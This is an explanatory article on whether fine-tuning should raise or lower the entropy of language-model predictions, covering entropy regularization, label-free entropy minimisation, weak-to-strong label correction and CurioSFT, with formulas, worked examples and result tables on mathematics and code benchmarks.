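DPO is still in use, although research interest has moved on. In *Lecture 6*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert associates the excitement about DPO methods with 2024, reinforcement learning with 2025 and tool use with 2026. Conservative DPO also limits only a model's confidence about which of two responses people would prefer. A model can be well calibrated about that and still be overconfident about whether either response is true.

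## Should fine-tuning raise or lower the entropy of a language model's predictions?

Whether fine-tuning should raise or lower entropy depends on how people will use the model. Lowering entropy can help a model that gets one attempt at each problem, provided its most probable answer is usually right. Preserving entropy can help when reinforcement learning comes next, because that stage depends on varied attempts. Both approaches have raised accuracy in mathematics. Their effect on calibration is mostly unmeasured, but lowering entropy probably worsens it.

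### One demonstration, many correct solutions

In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns from demonstrations, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. A problem usually has many correct solutions, but the training data often contain only one. A *verifier*, a program that checks the final number or runs the code, accepts any of them. In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari argue that cross-entropy suits this situation badly because it depends only on the probability of the demonstrated solution, not on how the model divides the remaining probability between other correct solutions and wrong ones.

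Their loss for each token is

L = H(q, p) + λH(p)

This is a confidence penalty with β = −λ or, apart from an overall scale, soft bootstrapping with ε = λ/(1+λ). They let gradients pass through the entropy, so the term does reward confidence. Their largest λ, 8, corresponds to ε = 0.89, far above Reed and colleagues' best soft setting of 0.05.

The case against plain cross-entropy rests on an example with three possible answers, of which the third is always wrong:

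| Model | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 (wrong) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Rival, where it favours answer 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.900 |
| Rival, where it favours answer 2 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.900 |

Each rival model gives one answer to each question a probability of 0.625, and there is a rival for every possible combination of these answers. If no question occurs twice in the training data, some rival gives the demonstrated answer this probability every time. Its cross-entropy is −ln 0.625 = 0.470, against 0.693 for the demonstrator, so training selects a rival that is wrong a quarter of the time over the demonstrator, which is never wrong. More data do not solve the problem, because for any number of demonstrations, a large enough pool of questions makes repeats reasonably unlikely.

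The entropy term can reverse the choice. With it, the rival's loss is 0.470 + 0.900λ and the demonstrator's is 0.693 + 0.693λ, so the demonstrator has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 1.08.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Dhanakshirur and colleagues also prove a positive result, for the loss −ln p(y) + λS_α(p), where y is the demonstrated answer and

S_α(p) = (Σₖ pₖ^α)^(1/(1−α))

This is an effective number of answers. It approaches the number of answers with nonzero probability as α approaches 0, and the exponential of the entropy as α approaches 1. The demonstrator above scores 2 at any α, while the rival scores between 2.46 and 3 for α between 0 and 1. If λ grows without limit and α shrinks to zero as the data increase, the selected model's error rate falls below any chosen tolerance with high probability.

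The theorem assumes that the demonstrator is one of the candidate models and never gives a wrong answer. Every probability must be either zero or at least some fixed minimum. The candidates may assign probabilities in infinitely many ways, as long as there are only finitely many different sets of answers that they rule out.

These assumptions fit language models poorly. A softmax demonstrator gives every possible answer some probability, so it could avoid all errors only if every answer were correct. The experiments also penalise the ordinary entropy of each token at a fixed λ, instead of letting α shrink towards zero. Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested several values of α on school mathematics. Values from 0.5 to 2 worked about equally well, but α = 0.1 gave no clear benefit, and α = 0.25 with λ = 8 cut accuracy from 47.2% to 18.8%. The theorem explains why ruling out answers could help,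 but not the gains below.

### Results on mathematics and code

Dhanakshirur and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K (school word problems) and MBPP (short Python tasks), and one with 7 billion on MATH (competition problems). They tested each model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and by sampling at a temperature of 0.8. The brackets show the best λ:

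| Task | Greedy, cross-entropy | Greedy, entropy term | Sampled, cross-entropy | Sampled, entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.1% | 58.2% (8) | 38.3% | 57.3% (8) |
| MBPP | 52.7% | 57.1% (1) | 42.2% | 52.4% (1) |
| MATH | 42.0% | 47.2% (4) | 37.0% | 46.8% (8) |

On GSM8K, greedy accuracy rose with each increase in λ up to 8, the highest value tested, but on MBPP most of the gain had disappeared by λ = 3. The gains under sampling are about twice as large, partly because sharper predictions have the same effect as a lower temperature. Greedy decoding is the fairer test because rescaling the logits cannot change its output.

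The comparison lacks the models' scores before fine-tuning. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.0% for the same 7-billion-parameter model on the 500 MATH problems from which Dhanakshirur and colleagues drew their 200. The prompts and answer checks differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 32-point gap. Fine-tuning on 1,000 textbook-style solutions probably lowered the model's accuracy, and the entropy term recovered about a sixth of the drop.

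This suggests that the term also helps because, at high λ, it lets a model keep its own predictions when demonstrations conflict with them. In the earlier calculation for soft bootstrapping, a model could keep predicting a class other than the label once ε reached 0.78, which corresponds to λ = 3.6. With two possible tokens and λ = 8, a model that gives a probability above about 0.57 to the token missing from the demonstration will move towards giving it 0.96.

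Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the reasoning from the GSM8K solutions, which left a single correct output for each problem. Accuracy was 11.2% with cross-entropy. It did not reliably improve at any λ, and it fell to 5.6% at λ = 8. They say this supports their theory because there were no alternative solutions to protect. But a model that is right 11% of the time also has few preferences worth keeping, so the result fits both explanations.

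### Lowering entropy without labels

Agarwal and colleagues removed the demonstrations altogether. In one method, the model writes its own solutions and training directly minimises the entropy of each token. Another uses reinforcement learning, with low entropy as the only reward. They compared these methods with ordinary fine-tuning and with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, which reward verified answers. All the models have about 7 billion parameters:

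| Training | Labels | Mathematics, average | Coding, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | yes | 25.7% | 18.3% |
| GRPO | yes | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| RLOO | yes | 43.9% | 27.5% |
| Direct entropy minimisation | none | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Low token entropy as reward | none | 42.9% | 27.0% |

Minimising entropy can work without labels because it makes the model settle on whichever answer it already prefers. If the model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, minimising entropy moves them to 1 and 0. This helps when the model's preferences are good, but adds no information about which answer is right.

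The method's failures fit this account. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on the same mathematics tests rose from 19.6% to at most 20.5%, while RLOO reached 25.6%. A Qwen model went from 65.9% to at most 66.3% on predicting a particular person's values from their earlier statements. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that entropy minimisation needs a model that is already capable and tends to be more confident when it is correct.

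Other experiments suggest that the models learn little that is new. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that training on a single unlabelled example produces gains comparable to those from large-scale reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement may be in following instructions. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models often start with scores near zero because they fail to follow instructions, which makes the later gains look large.

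Another concern is that a model may have seen the test problems during pretraining. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* pretrains a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on strictly decontaminated data and still finds substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding, so contamination cannot explain the whole effect.

Entropy minimisation can also target meaning instead of wording. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* minimises *semantic entropy*, which treats answers with the same meaning as one answer. Training this way, without labels, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on mathematics from 33.7% to 51.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, from 32.1% to 50.1%.

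Agarwal and colleagues also reduced entropy during generation, without any training. For each token, they lowered the entropy with a few steps of gradient descent on the logits, stopping at a minimum of 0.1 to 0.5 nats. This raised average accuracy in mathematics by 1.5 to 2.2 points on three models. Lowering the temperature until the entropy reached a target did better on two of the three. Greedy decoding, which reduces the entropy to zero, scored lower than both methods on every model.

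### Weak teachers and strong students

The idea of trusting a capable model over its labels has an earlier history in AI safety research. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As an analogy, they fine-tuned large models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones. They measured the *performance gap recovered*:

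(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 84% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 80% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Plain fine-tuning teaches the student to copy the teacher's mistakes as well as its knowledge. Burns and colleagues therefore mixed the student's own hardened predictions into the labels:

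L = (1−α)H(w, p) + αH(h, p)

Here w is the weak model's prediction, p is the student's and h is a one-hot version of p. This is hard label correction with ε = α. The weight α rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training and then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the right answer to a question is "no", the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student consistently favours "no":

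| Training completed | α | Target for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 20% and later | 0.75 | 0.18 |

After about 8% of training, the target stops favoring the weak label's class. An α of 0.5 is enough to override any of the weak labels because they are soft; with a one-hot label, it would give the two classes equal probability.

Instead of rounding each probability separately, the hardening step sets h to "yes" for the half of each batch with the highest probability of "yes", and to "no" for the rest. This stops the student from drifting towards the same answer for every example, but it requires knowing how common each class is. Burns and colleagues knew this because they had balanced their datasets, and they consider the step practical only for tasks with few classes. It usually made little difference, though it helped considerably in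 a few settings.

On 22 two-class language tasks, the largest student, trained with the smallest teacher, recovered a median of about 25% of the gap with plain fine-tuning and nearly 80% with the added term. With the term, the student also repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes. When the two models were far apart in size, stopping training at the best point, judged by correct labels, added about 15 percentage points to the gap recovered under plain fine-tuning. It added only about 5 points with the added term, so the term had already prevented much of the overfitting to wrong labels.

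The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when student and teacher were close in size, and it failed on some datasets. Other methods did better on the other two kinds of task. For chess puzzles, training a chain of progressively larger models worked best. For predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap, and further training on the text of the conversations added 10 to 20 points.

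Burns and colleagues also give two reasons their analogy may be too optimistic. Language models learn a lot about how people think, so a future model might imitate human errors more easily than these students imitated a small model's. Many of the tasks had probably also appeared in the human-written text the students were trained on, whereas superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. Label correction needs a student whose own predictions are better than its labels, and Agarwal and colleagues' results with Llama illustrate that self-reinforcement achieves little when a model's predictions are poor.

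### The closest distribution with higher entropy

The opposite approach is to soften a model's predictions during fine-tuning. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, argue that cross-entropy on expert solutions makes models overconfident and leaves later reinforcement learning with too few alternatives to explore. They first tried a confidence penalty and found it hard to tune. At β = 0.06 it did not reliably improve accuracy, and at β = 0.08 and above it pushed some predictions towards uniform and destabilised training. The formula for the penalty's optimum helps explain this sensitivity. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, when only one next token is possible, its optimal probability falls from 0.99 at β = 0.06 to 0.89 at β = 0.08.

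Their method, CurioSFT, instead trains the model towards a softened copy of its own predictions. They prove that dividing the logits by a temperature is the best way to soften a prediction, in the sense of changing it least. Let r be the new distribution and Δ the required rise in entropy. The problem is to

minimise KL(r‖p) subject to H(r) ≥ H(p) + Δ

Using a multiplier μ for the entropy constraint, and setting the derivative with respect to each rₖ to zero, gives

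(1+μ) ln rₖ = ln pₖ + constant

So rₖ is proportional to pₖ^(1/(1+μ)). Since pₖ is proportional to exp(zₖ), this is the softmax of the logits divided by a temperature of 1+μ. Entropy always rises with temperature, so exactly one temperature gives the target entropy. Because the problem is convex, no other distribution that meets the target is closer.

How you raise the entropy matters most when the vocabulary is large. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 128,000 others are practically impossible. Raising the entropy from 0.33 to 0.50 nats with a temperature changes the two probabilities to about 0.8 and 0.2. Mixing in 1% of a uniform distribution produces the same entropy, but almost all of the increase comes from the impossible tokens, and the plausible alternative stays at about 0.1.

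CurioSFT takes the softened predictions from a copy of the model that changes more slowly than the model itself. It also chooses a separate temperature for each token, aiming for an entropy increase of

Δ = 0.5 · σ(2(H − 1.2))

where H is the copy's entropy at that token and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. A nearly certain token with an entropy of 0.1 gets a target increase of 0.05 nats, and an uncertain one with an entropy of 2.2 gets 0.44. The aim is to leave facts and numbers alone while encouraging variety at points where the reasoning could branch. In the terms used for label correction, CurioSFT uses a temperature above 1, the reverse of the sharpening in ProSelfLC.

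### Accuracy before and after reinforcement learning

Wang, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and then applied GRPO. DFT, PSFT and GEM are existing methods meant to limit overconfidence or large changes during fine-tuning. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics tests:

| Fine-tuning method | Entropy (nats) | After fine-tuning | After GRPO | Gain from GRPO |
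|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% | 6.0 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% | 5.2 |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% | 6.5 |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% | 6.9 |

CurioSFT had the highest accuracy at both stages and gained the most from reinforcement learning. On three tests outside mathematics, it led plain cross-entropy by 2.9 points after fine-tuning and 2.4 after GRPO. The final advantage in mathematics was smaller with other models, at 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.0 for Llama 3.1 8B.

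Entropy alone does not predict the gain from GRPO. PSFT had nearly the same entropy as plain cross-entropy but gained 1.3 points more, and GEM had the highest entropy without gaining the most. A confidence penalty raised entropy to 0.36 and slightly lowered accuracy after fine-tuning, to 48.1%, but the comparison after GRPO omits it. Plain fine-tuning doubled the original model's entropy of 0.15, which complicates the account of fine-tuning as a collapse in entropy, although entropy may have peaked and then declined during training.

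### Single attempts, repeated attempts and honest probabilities

CurioSFT and the entropy-minimising term both improved on plain cross-entropy for Qwen2.5 models solving mathematics problems, so the direction of the entropy change cannot explain both gains. The starting points were very different. Dhanakshirur and colleagues' model already followed instructions well, and fine-tuning seems to have harmed it. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 21.2% to 48.5%. Both added terms use the model's own ranking of tokens, which may matter more than entropy. However, simply penalising departures from the original model lowered accuracy to 46.6% in the CurioSFT experiments, so preserving old behaviour is not enough. Neither study tested the other's term on its own data.

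Whether to raise or lower entropy also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each question. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.4. On average, one attempt succeeds half the time. If training removes all the entropy, the model always solves the first question and never the second, so the average is still 50%. But with eight attempts at each question, the original model would find the right answer about 99% of the time, while the model without entropy would still find it only 50% of the time.

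GRPO depends on that variety. It compares several attempts at the same question, and the comparison provides no training signal if they all fail. Wang, Gu and colleagues used eight attempts per question. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the eight is correct is 57%, but this falls to 8% if sharpening cuts the chance per attempt to 1%. Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested only single attempts, and leave open whether their term would help with majority voting or with choosing the best of several answers.

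Calibration is a separate aim, and the entropy-minimising loss works against it. If demonstrators choose one of two valid tokens 60% of the time, an ideal model trained with this loss gives that token a probability of about 0.82 at λ = 1 and 0.99 at λ = 8. Burns and colleagues' loss likewise sets a target of at least 0.75 for the student's hardened answer once α reaches 0.75, however uncertain the student was. CurioSFT lowers confidence instead, but higher entropy does not show that confidence matches accuracy.

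None of these four studies reports calibration error in its main results. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* comes closer by tracking accuracy and confidence during training. It finds that the two correlate most strongly when confidence is measured on the last few tokens of a response, but a model can be severely overconfident even when the correlation is strong. Huang and colleagues did measure expected calibration error (ECE) for label smoothing, and found that label smoothing reduced it on multiple-choice questions.

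Dhanakshirur and colleagues' accuracy figures give an indirect sign of overconfidence. On GSM8K, sampled accuracy was 11 points below greedy accuracy after cross-entropy training, but the two differed by only 1 point at λ = 8. The most likely reason is that the λ = 8 model gives nearly the same answer every time. If so, its confidence, measured by how often its samples agree, is close to 1, although only 58% of its answers are right.
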